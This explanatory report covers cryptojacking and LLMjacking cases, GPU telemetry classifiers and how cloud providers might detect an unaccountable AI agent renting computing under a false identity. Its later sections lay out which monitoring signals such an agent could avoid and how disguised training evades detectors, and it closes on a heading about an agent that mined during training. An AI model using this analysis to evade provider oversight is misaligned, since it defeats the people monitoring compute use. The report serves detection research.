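Parks ran two companies, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, and registered accounts with email addresses at their domains. At the Seattle provider he opened five accounts under various names and repeatedly asked for expensive GPU machines, according to a news report reposted by CCStartup. He told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed. The providers still gave him higher levels of service and, as prosecutors alleged in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), let him defer his bills.

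A training site with thousands of simultaneous users would need many machines, so the customer's story was a plausible reason for such a large order. A provider could have checked the story by measuring outbound traffic, since video lessons for 10,000 students would send out a great deal of data, while a mining machine sends only a few megabytes a day. Prosecutors don't mention anyone making that comparison.

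The providers asked Parks about "questionable data usage" and his growing unpaid balances, but prosecutors said he deflected these questions. His unusual usage attracted attention, but it doesn't seem to be why the providers suspended his accounts. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* quotes the reason for two of the suspensions as "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". Both times, Parks was using a new account within a day.

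"Fraudulent activity" could include mining, but it describes false names and broken promises to pay at least as well. Prosecutors also alleged that Parks had tricked the Seattle provider's employees into not discovering what he was doing. They would have had little reason to allege this if the provider had identified the mining and suspended him for it. Parks most likely lost the accounts because he didn't pay.

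Parks used about $3.60 of computing for each dollar of cryptocurrency he mined, far less than the $53 Sysdig estimated for TeamTNT. He mined partly on GPUs, and coin prices were high in 2021. Even so, he would have lost about $2.5 million if he had paid his bills.

Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025, a federal judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. Wire fraud means deceiving someone to obtain money or property, so the case rested on what Parks told the providers and failed to pay them. He could have committed the same crime by using the machines for something other than mining.

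### A miner with someone else's credit card

Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, first mined on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, under his own name. He opened an account in 2016, and AWS barred him after a few months because he couldn't pay, according to the court report *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services*.

The next year, Ho obtained personal details of Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the games company Riot Games, and took over his online American Express account. On 3 November 2017 he opened an AWS account in Merrill's name. AWS suspended it several times to verify the customer's identity. Each time, Ho got the documents he needed from Merrill's card account. He also forged a driving licence using a photograph of Merrill he had found online. The checks could not expose Ho because the identity and card he was using were real.

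In December, Ho used about $1.87 million worth of computing. The charges to Merrill's card failed, but he persuaded AWS to keep the machines running. In January he used another $3.21 million worth. AWS suspended the account on 27 January, 85 days after he had opened it. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024), it did so because it had repeatedly emailed "Merrill" about payment without success.

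AWS almost certainly noticed Ho. For a brief period, he was one of its largest consumers of "data usage by volume", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (2019). Mining moves very little data, so prosecutors may have meant computing. AWS was clearly worried about who he was and whether he would pay, but the public accounts don't suggest that it knew he was mining.

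Prosecutors also said that Merrill's financial staff paid some of the bills before anyone discovered the fraud. The mining continued while AWS was receiving this money. The sums were probably small, though. According to The Star (2022), Ho used about $5.2 million of AWS services in Merrill's name. December and January account for nearly all of that, leaving roughly $100,000 for November. A few weeks of paid mining can't show what AWS would have done about a customer who paid for years.

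Ho used the same identity to obtain about $250,000 worth of computing from Google. A Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2022, and Merrill got the money back.

### What the providers' terms allow

When Parks was mining, AWS probably had no general rule against mining by paying customers. Diffchecker's *AWS Terms and Conditions* compares two versions of AWS's terms from early 2022, and neither has a mining clause among the rules that apply to every service. AWS did ban mining on free offers. Under its free-tier terms of August 2018, which AWS (2025) keeps for customers on its older offers, it can suspend the miner or simply charge the normal price, so its main concern seems to have been giving computing away.

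Microsoft had a similar policy at the time. In February 2022, a user asked about it on Microsoft's support forum (Ex DrEAMeR, *Can we do crypto mining in azure pay as you go subscription?*). An outside expert replied that paying customers could mine but would spend more than they earned. A Microsoft employee added that this loss was "a strong indication of fraudulent activity", such as using a payment method without permission. A provider can't infer fraud from AI work in the same way, because many customers have good reasons to pay for it.

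Microsoft began requiring approval for cryptocurrency mining on Azure on 1 December 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022). BetaNews' *Microsoft slaps cryptomining ban on Azure users* reports that the rule applied to new licences immediately and to existing ones at renewal. Microsoft said that mining could disrupt its services and often came with fraud, but that it might approve mining for security research. Cryptonewz (2022) describes Google's policy as similar, and The Paypers reports that France's OVH and the American provider DigitalOcean also restrict mining "in some form".

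AWS later moved in the same direction and then went further. In August 2025, it prohibited mining without its prior written approval (AWS, 2025). By May 2026, it had removed that exception, so its terms now ban all mining, including by a customer's own users (AWS, 2026).

A provider that bans mining can suspend a miner who has paid every bill, without proving fraud. No comparable rule covers ordinary AI training or inference. However, AWS requires customers to give accurate information when they register or request higher limits, and it already did in early 2022. Parks would have broken this rule by inventing students, even if he had paid in full. A paying agent with a false identity would break it too, but AWS would need some reason to doubt the identity before enforcing the rule.

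There is little public evidence of providers enforcing these bans against customers who paid. AWS barred Ho in 2016 for failing to pay, and non-payment was at least part of the reason for suspending Parks. The CodeShip customers who mined on cheap plans did pay, but less than the cost of the computing they used. AWS can also bill customers more often when it suspects fraud or a risk of non-payment, which limits its losses without requiring it to find out what they are running.

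Providers may well have closed the accounts of some paying miners without publicity. A customer who lost an account for breaking a clear rule would have little reason to complain, and the provider would have no unpaid bill to report to the police.

### North Korean hackers who paid for mining

One group of criminals did pay. *APT43* (Plan, Ta and colleagues, 2023) describes this North Korean spying group, which Mandiant had tracked since 2018. The group, also called APT43, steals cryptocurrency to fund its operations. Stolen coins are awkward to spend because many cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, keep a public record of payments, so investigators can follow the coins from one wallet to the next.

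APT43 got around this by renting mining capacity:

1. It paid a hash-rental or cloud-mining service, a business that runs mining machines on behalf of its customers.
2. The service's machines mined cryptocurrency.
3. The proceeds went to a different wallet that APT43 had chosen.

No payment on the public record links APT43's original wallet to the new one. The service could still have a record of the link in its own files, since it took the payment and received the new wallet's address.

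If APT43 spent $10,000 in stolen bitcoin on cloud mining and got back $7,000 in newly mined coins, the $3,000 that an honest customer would count as a loss would be a 30% fee for clean money. CyberScoop's *North Korean hackers turn to ‘cloud mining’ for crypto* reports that the method also seemed to help the group avoid mixers, services that shuffle many people's coins together and were under growing police scrutiny. The group needed only modest sums, mostly to rent servers and buy website domains.

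In the passage that The Block's *North Korean group used crypto to launder stolen funds* cites, Mandiant says only that APT43 "likely" paid for the mining with stolen bitcoin. Mandiant doesn't report how much the group spent or whether any of the services became suspicious.

The case shows that a renter can have a reason to mine at a loss. It is weaker evidence about detection at a cloud provider, because these services sell mining. APT43's machines were doing what the seller expected, and only the source of the money was illicit. According to Plan and colleagues, APT43 also created cover identities to buy tools and infrastructure for its spying, and those purchases are closer to what a paying AI agent would do.

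### Who noticed the miners

A former employee can also look like an ordinary customer to the provider. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, alleged in *Northern Minnesota Man Indicted for “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2024) that Joshua Armbrust resigned from the payment company Digital River in February 2020 and later mined Ether on the company's AWS account. The mining cost Digital River more than $45,000 and earned Armbrust about $7,000.

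The table compares this case with the others described so far.

| Case | Who noticed | Signal | Time before detection or suspension | Who was losing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2017–18 | AWS | Failed payments and unanswered emails | 85 days | AWS and, at first, Merrill |
| Parks, 2021 | The providers | Unpaid bills, suspected fraud | Not reported for each account; about eight months in all | The providers |
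| Armbrust, 2020–21 | Not reported | Not reported | Mining lasted up to six months | Former employer |
| Hijacked Azure accounts, 2022–23 | Microsoft | Risky logins, quota increases, unusual GPU orders | Not reported | Account owners |
| Amazon campaign, 2025 | AWS | Unusual logins and commands, known pool domains | Not reported | Account owners |
| Hijacked AI gateway, 2026 | Darktrace | Repeated connections to a pool | Not reported; the alert was automatic | Machine's owner |
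| PurpleUrchin, 2019–22 | Sysdig | Suspicious public container image | About three years | Free services |
| Longest-running CI miner | Li and colleagues | Pool or wallet address in public files | At least 33 months | CI service |
| APT43's rented mining | Mandiant | Investigation of the group | Not reported | Victims of the original thefts |

The two longest detection delays were for miners on free services, where no customer received a surprising bill. Ho, who ran up a debt of millions, lasted less than three months. But with so few cases, and some of the delays unknown, we can't tell how strongly the size of the loss affects the speed of detection.

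None of the cases involves a cloud customer who mined, paid every bill with their own money and lost the account anyway. Such customers are quite plausibly very rare, because they would lose money on every coin they mined. Providers may also fail to notice them, or notice and say nothing. If these customers are rare, providers have had little practice at finding miners who pay their own bills.

### The miners nobody caught

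Every case in the table is one that somebody discovered. Providers sometimes publish how many miners they have found, as Docker did, but none publishes how many it has missed. The number of detections can't fill this gap. If there are *N* miners and a provider detects a fraction *d* of them, it makes *N* × *d* detections. Suppose a provider reports 1,000 in a year:

- If it detects 95% of miners, there were about 1,053, and it missed 53.
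- If it detects 20%, there were 5,000, and it missed 4,000.

The provider would publish the same figure in both situations. A rise to 1,200 detections the following year could mean either more mining or better detection.

Miners who escape detection may also differ from those who are caught. Suppose 1,000 miners never pay their bills and 100 always do. If the provider finds 90% of the non-payers when their bills become overdue, but only 5% of the payers, it will know of 900 miners who didn't pay and five who did. Anyone studying the known cases would conclude that more than 99% of miners don't pay, when the true figure is about 91%. They would also conclude that overdue bills are an excellent way to catch miners, without learning that the method misses almost all the miners who pay.

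Criminal cases are an even more selective sample, since police and prosecutors are more likely to pursue large losses. Ho also impersonated a man named Harold Borland and obtained $21 worth of computing from AWS. That offence appears in the court reports because police were already investigating the $5 million fraud, and a miner who had committed only that offence would probably never have been taken to court.

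A provider could estimate how many miners it misses by comparing two detection methods. Suppose a list of pool addresses flags 800 miners and memory scans flag 500, with 400 flagged by both. The address list caught 400 of the 500 miners that the scans found, or 80%. If it catches the same share of all miners, the total is 800/0.8, or 1,000. The two methods together found 900, so about 100 remain undetected.

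This estimate works only if evading one method doesn't make a miner more likely to evade the other. Someone careful enough to hide the pool behind a relay may also alter the mining program so that its memory pages don't match. Such miners would appear on neither list, and the estimate would be too low.

The provider could instead run miners of its own on accounts that its detection staff don't know about. If it planted 200 and the staff found 180, the detection rate for those miners would be 90%. To learn how well the staff detect miners who pay, it would have to include accounts with a plausible business, a long history and no overdue bills.

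## What GPU measurements reveal about AI workloads

A customer who pays every bill gives the provider little reason to investigate, but the provider still measures the machines it rents out. It can usually tell from those measurements whether a GPU is training a model or running a finished one (inference), without reading the customer's code or data. It can tell much less about who is running the model or why.

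### What providers already record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments enlist cloud providers to help enforce AI rules. A US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Heim and colleagues argued that a provider could check such reports largely with information it already had.

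| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of machine, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Readings from a group of machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the work, probably making it slower |
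| Readings from one machine | GPU utilization, memory traffic | Some do | Only by changing the work, probably making it slower |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

The simplest way to classify a customer's work is to look only at the billing records. Someone who orders tens of thousands of GPUs with fast connections between them is probably training a very large model. The provider can also estimate the most computing the customer could have done by multiplying together the number of GPUs, their top speed, the share of that speed they are likely to reach, and the length of the rental.

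Suppose an AI agent rents eight of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs for 30 days. Each can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and Heim and colleagues assume that a training run reaches 34% of that speed. The total is about 7 × 10²¹ calculations, roughly 1/14,000 of the reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for a few very large customers and would have the provider ignore the vast majority of jobs, including this agent's.

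A provider would need readings from the machines to classify work more precisely. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to keep their GPUs busy at a fairly constant level, exchange data between machines in regular patterns, and send little to the internet. They interviewed six providers and learned that companies often already collect such readings to improve their services.

They also suggested asking large customers what they intended to run and comparing their answers with the readings. That might have exposed Charles Parks's story about his online students as false. But an agent could truthfully say it was running a language model, and the readings would match.

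In 2024 the evidence for this kind of classification was fairly limited. Classifiers had reached 95% accuracy in telling apart ten kinds of AI model, but the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Why training looks different from inference

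An AI model contains a large set of numbers called parameters. During inference, the GPU combines the input with these parameters to produce an output, a calculation called the forward pass. Training repeats a longer cycle:

1. The GPU does a forward pass on some training data and measures the error in the output.
2. In a backward pass, it calculates how changing each parameter would affect the error.
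3. It adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, then starts again with more data.

The backward pass takes about twice as many calculations as the forward pass. For a language model with seven billion parameters, a forward pass takes roughly 14 billion calculations per token (a word or part of a word), and training takes about 42 billion. Rahman and Tajdari therefore estimate that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. They argue that nobody can remove this difference and still update the parameters, which training requires.

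A provider that measures only power use doesn't know how many tokens a customer has processed. Running inference on three million tokens takes about as much calculation as training on one million, so the provider can't tell the two apart from total energy use alone.

Another simple measure is the number of calculations a GPU does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 set-ups that involved no training, mostly ordinary inference, and 101 of the 286 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. They concluded that a detector has to look at how the readings change over time.

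### Nine readings, once a second

The classifier uses nine readings from NVIDIA's standard management software: the percentages of time that the GPU and its memory are busy, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which the GPU sends and receives data. Collecting these readings once a second does not measurably slow the customer's work, and the readings contain none of that work's content.

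Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 for data centres. The 867 training runs included 421 that they disguised as something else. Inference accounted for 352 runs, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included 36 cryptocurrency mining runs, along with scientific calculations, video processing and idle GPUs.

They divided the recordings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features from each. Many are simple statistics, such as the average power draw and how much it varies. Others measure how the power draw changes over time, including whether it repeats. For example, a GPU in training might repeatedly draw 600 watts for four seconds and then 400 watts for one. Its power draw would average 560 watts, and each reading would match the one five seconds earlier. A GPU answering people's questions might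 have the same average, but its power draw would rise and fall irregularly as questions arrived. A feature that compares readings five seconds apart would distinguish the two workloads despite their equal averages.

Other features track the total energy used, whether power and memory use rise together, and how quickly memory use levels off after the start. The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the trees then vote on the classification.

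For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the classification into two steps. The first forest uses all the features to classify the work as AI or not. If it is AI, a second forest classifies it as training or inference, without the features for absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Those levels depend heavily on the GPU and the model, so a classifier that relied on them could mislabel inference on a large model as training.

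The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well. A provider could demand stronger evidence before flagging a customer, which would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

The 98.2% figure partly reflects the study's mix of work, since 62% of the runs were training. For a provider whose customers mostly run inference, the false-positive rate matters more. The result also covers only the distinction between training and everything else, so mining and inference both count as "not training".

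### New hardware, new programs and disguised training

A classifier is much more useful if a provider doesn't have to rebuild it for each new chip. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on eight of nine GPU models and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each model. It was always at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work. When they trained it on a single consumer GPU instead, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%. Gangwal and colleagues' mining detector had a similar problem with new processors.

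Many of the programs probably ran on several of the nine GPUs, so data from a new chip did not always come from a new program. In a separate test on undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari left one program at a time out of the training data, and the classifier was 97.6% accurate on the omitted programs.

They also spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and then improving the classifier. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. On disguises missing from its training data, its average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% including those that Rahman and Tajdari designed by studying how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Those were the hardest to detect, and the classifier caught only 43 to 87% of them before it was trained on examples. On machines where several GPUs trained a model together, it detected at least 99.6% of the disguised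 training.

Disguising training can be expensive. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested four disguises and found that they reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. At 69%, a customer would pay for more than three times as many GPU hours to finish the same training. An agent that only ran a model wouldn't have this expense, because it would have no training to hide.

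All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power figures on one desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket. For ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. But an operator who controls the monitoring software could send false readings. Cloud customers usually have less control because the provider runs the hypervisor. Some customers, however, rent a whole physical machine without a hypervisor, and Heim and colleagues note that GPU utilization is difficult to collect from these machines.

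### Other ways to measure a GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the monitoring software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. The probe took ten million readings a second, fast enough to show changes within a single training cycle. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the GPU adjusted the model's parameters, probably because memory speed limits this step and the GPU calculates less.

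The researchers recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work for five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. It had not been trained on any of the four disguises either, but it detected at least 99% of training under three of them. Under the fourth, it detected 48 to 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after the researchers added a rule to detect the power dip.

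The probe doesn't slow the GPU, but someone has to install and protect it. That would be easier for a cloud provider than for an outside inspector, because the provider owns the building. Nearly all the useful information was at fairly low frequencies, and the classifier worked almost as well with about 39,000 readings a second, so a provider might be able to use cheaper equipment. But the study covers only one GPU, and a provider would need to know whether the method works on others.

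*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers what an inspector could learn without trusting the machine or its GPU. The inspector sends the GPU a puzzle, in one version much like the puzzles miners solve, and times the answer. The answer takes longer if the GPU is also running a language model, and larger models cause longer delays.

Another version tests the GPU's memory. The inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that uses all of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a large model, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late.

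These tests show how busy a GPU is or how full its memory is, but they can't distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the tests give wrong answers. The continuous puzzles used extra power, and most of them noticeably slowed the customer's work. The memory test barely affected speed, but it took up most of the GPU's memory (commonly 80 gigabytes in total), which a paying customer would be unlikely to accept.

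*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a different problem, checking the size of a model without seeing the model itself. For example, a company that pays for answers from a large model may suspect that the seller is using a smaller, cheaper one. The system reads performance counters inside the GPU and checks whether they are consistent with the claimed size. In tests described on the project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, the researchers set the claimed minimum 25% above or below the model's true size and checked whether the system detected the false claims.

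Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's accuracy at 87 to 93%, which can't be compared directly with their own 98.2% because the tasks differ. The difference in overhead is clearer. They report that collecting Wave's counters adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-second answer would take 13 to 54 seconds. A provider could use such a method for occasional inspections, but not to monitor every customer continuously.

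### An agent's inference and a company's chatbot

The paying agent would mostly run inference. It would send text to a model, receive a plan or a command, carry it out, and send the result back. A perfect version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would label this "not training", but it would give a bank's customer-service chatbot the same label, so the label would not distinguish the two.

None of these studies tries to identify who is running a model or why. If the agent trained its own model, the classifier could probably detect the training, but many companies also rent GPUs for training. Heim and colleagues wrote that details such as which model a customer runs could not be verified without seeing the customer's code or data. Wave has since made it possible to check a model's size, but a bank and an agent could easily run the same model.

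There also appears to be no published test of whether outside measurements can distinguish an agent's inference from a chatbot's, but several studies from 2026 describe differences that a detector might use. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that agent systems differ from ordinary language-model services in response time, number of tokens, data movement and cost. Agents often spend much of their time on work outside the model, such as searching documents or running code. An agent with a GPU to itself might therefore leave it idle while another program finishes, then use it heavily for a few seconds.

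AI workloads can also differ greatly in energy use. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a single coding agent used about 58 joules for each token the model produced, about 63 times the 0.92 joules used by a server handling 16 requests a second. The server could process many requests together, whereas the agent made one request at a time and had to send the model more and more text as its task went on. The agent's other programs used energy too.

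A provider couldn't easily use this ratio to find agents, because it would need to know how many tokens the model had produced, which standard GPU readings don't include. The ratio also partly reflects how busy each server was. A chatbot with a single user would also lose the efficiency of processing requests together, and 50 agents sharing a model would regain some of it.

The ratio of input to output may be a better clue. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) examined 11.69 million requests to a large service that runs models for agents. The median input was about 70,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the median output was 188 tokens. Most chatbot questions are far shorter than those inputs, although a chatbot that summarizes long contracts would also have long inputs and short outputs.

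This pattern could cause a false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari found that when a model processes its input, the number of calculations per byte can be almost the same as in training. An agent that keeps processing long inputs might therefore look more like a training run than a chatbot does. This mistake may not happen, because their classifier also uses rhythm and serving software often saves its work on text it has already processed. Nobody has tested this, and Rahman and Tajdari say their study leaves out some common kinds of work, including inference for many users at once.

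*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) used a more direct method to track which requests belonged to which agent. It gave each run of an agent its own access key and sent all the run's requests through a gateway that recorded them. A company that sells access to a model could keep similar records, because it receives the requests. A provider that only rents out the GPU doesn't receive them, because the customer's own software handles them inside the rented machine.

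Even a reliable agent detector would flag many ordinary customers. The service with the 11.69 million requests exists because many people and companies run agents. To find an agent without an accountable owner, the provider would need account information, which GPU readings don't contain.

### Whether a steady load stands out

A company's chatbot might get little use at night, when people are asleep, while an autonomous agent might keep running. A provider could therefore look for GPUs that are as busy at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m.

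The measurements in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* suggest that this would be harder than it sounds. On weekday nights, requests to the service, which has more than 10,000 GPUs, fell to 17.6% of the daytime level, but power use fell only to 80%, so power use per request was about four and a half times as high as during the day. GPU utilization fell from 74.8% to 61.4%.

One likely reason is that a GPU can process many requests together. It may be busy almost continuously whether it is serving five users or fifty, so the daily rhythm obvious in the requests is much weaker in the utilization readings a provider would see.

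If a customer's GPUs stayed at 75% utilization day and night, they would be about 14 percentage points busier at night than this service's average. A provider could measure that difference but couldn't infer much from it, because a company could have the same flat load if it had users in both Europe and Asia, processed documents overnight, or trained models. Heim and colleagues associated constant utilization with training and variable utilization with inference, so a provider that followed their rule might mistake an agent with steady utilization for a company training a model.

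These figures are averages over thousands of GPUs, and a single GPU could be far less steady. They also come from one service that specializes in agents, which may be busier at night than a service for human users. To judge whether one customer's steady inference was unusual, a cloud provider would need the same figures for each of its own customers, including those who train models and those who leave rented GPUs idle.

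## Stolen AI computing and AI agents caught using computing without permission

GPU readings can show that a rented machine is running a language model, but not whether anyone authorized it. Criminals now steal computing to run AI models, so victims and cloud providers have to distinguish unwanted AI work from the large amount that customers want. In a few other cases, an AI agent itself used computers without permission and was caught.

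### Two ways to steal AI computing

LLMjacking means running a large language model (LLM) on someone else's account or server without permission. Sysdig, which published *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, coined the term and dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024.

One form of stolen AI computing involves a hosted model, which a company such as Google runs on its own machines and sells by the token. A customer's program identifies itself with an API key, a long code that works like a password. Anyone who has the key can send requests to the model, and the company bills the key's owner. The thief doesn't need to run anything on the victim's machines.

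In the other form, the thief runs a model on machines that the victim owns or rents. The thief may break into a server that already has a GPU, or take over a cloud account and order new machines, as miners do. The model is usually open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters so anyone can download and run it.

The company running a hosted model receives every request, so it can look for abuse and block the account. When a thief runs an open-weight model on a stolen machine, only the victim and the cloud provider can notice.

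Losses can also grow much faster with a hosted model. A thief who orders machines has to stay within the account's quota. But Unit 42 explains that many AI companies set no limit on tokens and bill for usage later, because they don't want to interrupt customers whose needs are hard to predict.

### A million dollars in eight hours

The largest published losses are in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026), which is based on break-ins that Mandiant handled that year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, on three continents. Some victims' charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and some reached $1 million before the thieves lost access (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*).

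*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That averages about 17 calls a second, $2 a call and $125,000 an hour. To run up charges that fast by renting GPU machines at $32.77 an hour, a thief would need about 3,800 of them at once, far more than most customers' quotas allow.

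The thief was supplying a service called Jet Night, which sells unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google's researchers think Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys. They call such services "LLM Mixers", and found that often one group of criminals breaks into companies and another resells the access.

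As with cloud mining, the victim pays far more than the thief earns. Jet Night would need about 16,700 people to subscribe for a month at $60 each to take in the $1 million that this one victim lost. It can profit with fewer subscribers because it doesn't pay for the tokens.

Google contrasts these spikes with the "gradual resource consumption" of cryptojacking. The difference is one of degree, since miners on stolen accounts have also run up bills of thousands of dollars in a day. Still, Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to favor LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on. Consistent with that forecast, average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*.

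### How the victims noticed

There is less evidence about detection than about losses. Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and Markovic reports that they probably happened because victims had discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys. The outages don't show what first alerted the victims.

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, left an API key in a published project and forgot about it. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that someone used the key to make more than 60,000 requests overnight. The charges came to about $18,400, or 31 cents a request, despite a $1,400 spending cap. Davies found out from the bill in the morning.

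Blackpanda's *LLMjacking* (2026) describes a logistics group in Singapore that responded before any large bill arrived. In June 2026, the group's own staff found access keys and accounts that nobody had requested, along with a virtual machine large enough to stand out on a billing report. They cancelled the keys and stopped the machine within two hours. Blackpanda sells this kind of emergency help and uses the case to advertise it, but its account is unusually specific.

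Blackpanda examined the machine's disk and found no AI model, mining program or malware. The machine had run for about nine hours, and the intruder probably hadn't yet had time to install anything. A memory scan or a GPU reading would have found no sign of wrongdoing either. The staff recognized the machine as a problem because they knew nobody in the company had ordered it.

The intruder had taken over a session in which an employee was already signed in, so the login records initially showed nothing unfamiliar to flag. Blackpanda worked this out from the activity log, where the employee's account was issuing commands with no matching sign-in. Someone had offered the stolen credential for sale on a criminal marketplace a month earlier, and nobody at the company knew.

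Unit 42 responded to similar thefts in which charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone discovered and stopped the thefts. Customers may not notice a theft until the next bill, and thieves with a privileged account can delay discovery further by removing billing limits and turning off usage alerts and logs.

Some thieves watch closely what the victim might see. One group that collected keys from public GitHub pages tested them with requests too small to set off an alert. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim was losing. The intruder in Singapore also kept checking billing pages, and Blackpanda found no other activity in two of the four projects the intruder entered.

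These thieves were caught while using large amounts of computing, or while preparing to. Auth0, a company that makes login software, expects a billing alert to be the first sign of most thefts, but warns that customers may miss a thief who works "low and slow". Suppose a company normally spends $2,000 a day on a hosted model, and its alarm goes off only when spending differs from that by more than $300. A thief who used $100 worth of tokens a day would cost the company $36,500 in a year without setting off the alarm.

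### AI models in breached clouds

Spies have more reason than resellers to work slowly. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) covers a suspected case of spies using stolen computing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a hacking group that Google calls UNC6508 and links to China appears to have set up open-weight models inside cloud environments it had broken into. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research institutions for several years.

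Because the group ran its own model, its requests didn't go through the companies that sell hosted models. Those companies monitor how customers use their models, and Google has disabled accounts and other assets that hackers used with Gemini. Ticong (2026) points out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* that when hackers run their own model, detection depends more on the victim's own security.

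CyberScoop reports that UNC6508 broke into a medical research university in September 2023 and stayed in its systems undetected for 26 months, until November 2025. CyberScoop doesn't connect that break-in with the AI models, so the case doesn't show how long a stolen model can run.

The September report also covers an intruder whose methods were closer to a miner's. In April 2026, the intruder used an exposed GitHub access token to get into a company's cloud account and order powerful GPU machines. Mitchell adds that the intruder turned on AI services, installed tools for reaching models and asked for a higher GPU quota. A security team trained to look for miners would recognize nearly all of these steps, even though the machines were meant for AI.

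If UNC6508 used machines that its victims were already renting, it would have left much less evidence of this kind. Miners also leave less of it when they break into running servers. A model that ran during a GPU's idle hours would hardly change the bill and might only slow the customer's own work a bit.

### Which signals survive

Stolen AI work removes the strongest evidence that defenders had against miners. The table compares the two forms of LLMjacking.

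| Signal used against miners | Thief uses the victim's hosted model | Thief runs a model on the victim's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to a mining pool | None | None |
| Forbidden program in memory | No stolen machine to scan | Only ordinary AI software |
| GPU readings | Come from machines that may serve many customers | Can show inference, but not who started it |
| Logins and account changes | Useful if the thief signs in, adds keys or turns on services | Also useful for GPU orders and quota requests |
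| Rise in spending | Useful for heavy use | Useful for new machines, much less so for existing ones |

Sysdig's researchers, quoted by the trade news site MSSP Alert, wrote that mining causes an easily recognized rise in processor use, while someone who steals access to a language model only makes calls to the model. The victim's own programs make the same kind of call all day.

The signals that remain useful are signs of the theft itself, such as a new key, a GPU order in the middle of the night or a sudden bill, from which the victim can tell that somebody else is using the account. Sugue reports that thieves in several of Mandiant's cases turned on AI services the victim had never used, and that the researchers advise companies to treat this as a critical incident. This is a strong signal for those companies, but it would not indicate theft on a new account whose owner had opened it to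 use AI.

Defenders also have a partial substitute for lists of mining pools. Many resellers run the same few open-source gateway programs, and Unit 42 traced large numbers of malicious requests to websites that ran one of them. It published the internet addresses and domain names so that other companies could look for them. Its list also includes the standard label that programs written in Go attach to their web requests, but this is much weaker evidence because on its own it would flag many legitimate programs.

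Such a list works because resellers have to gather requests from many subscribers, just as mining pools gather work from many miners. Someone using a single stolen key for their own work wouldn't need a reseller's gateway. Criminals have also tried to disguise these connections. Markovic describes one who registered a domain name similar to the name of one of the victim's internal machines and sent the stolen traffic through it to a reseller.

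### ROME, an agent that mined during its training

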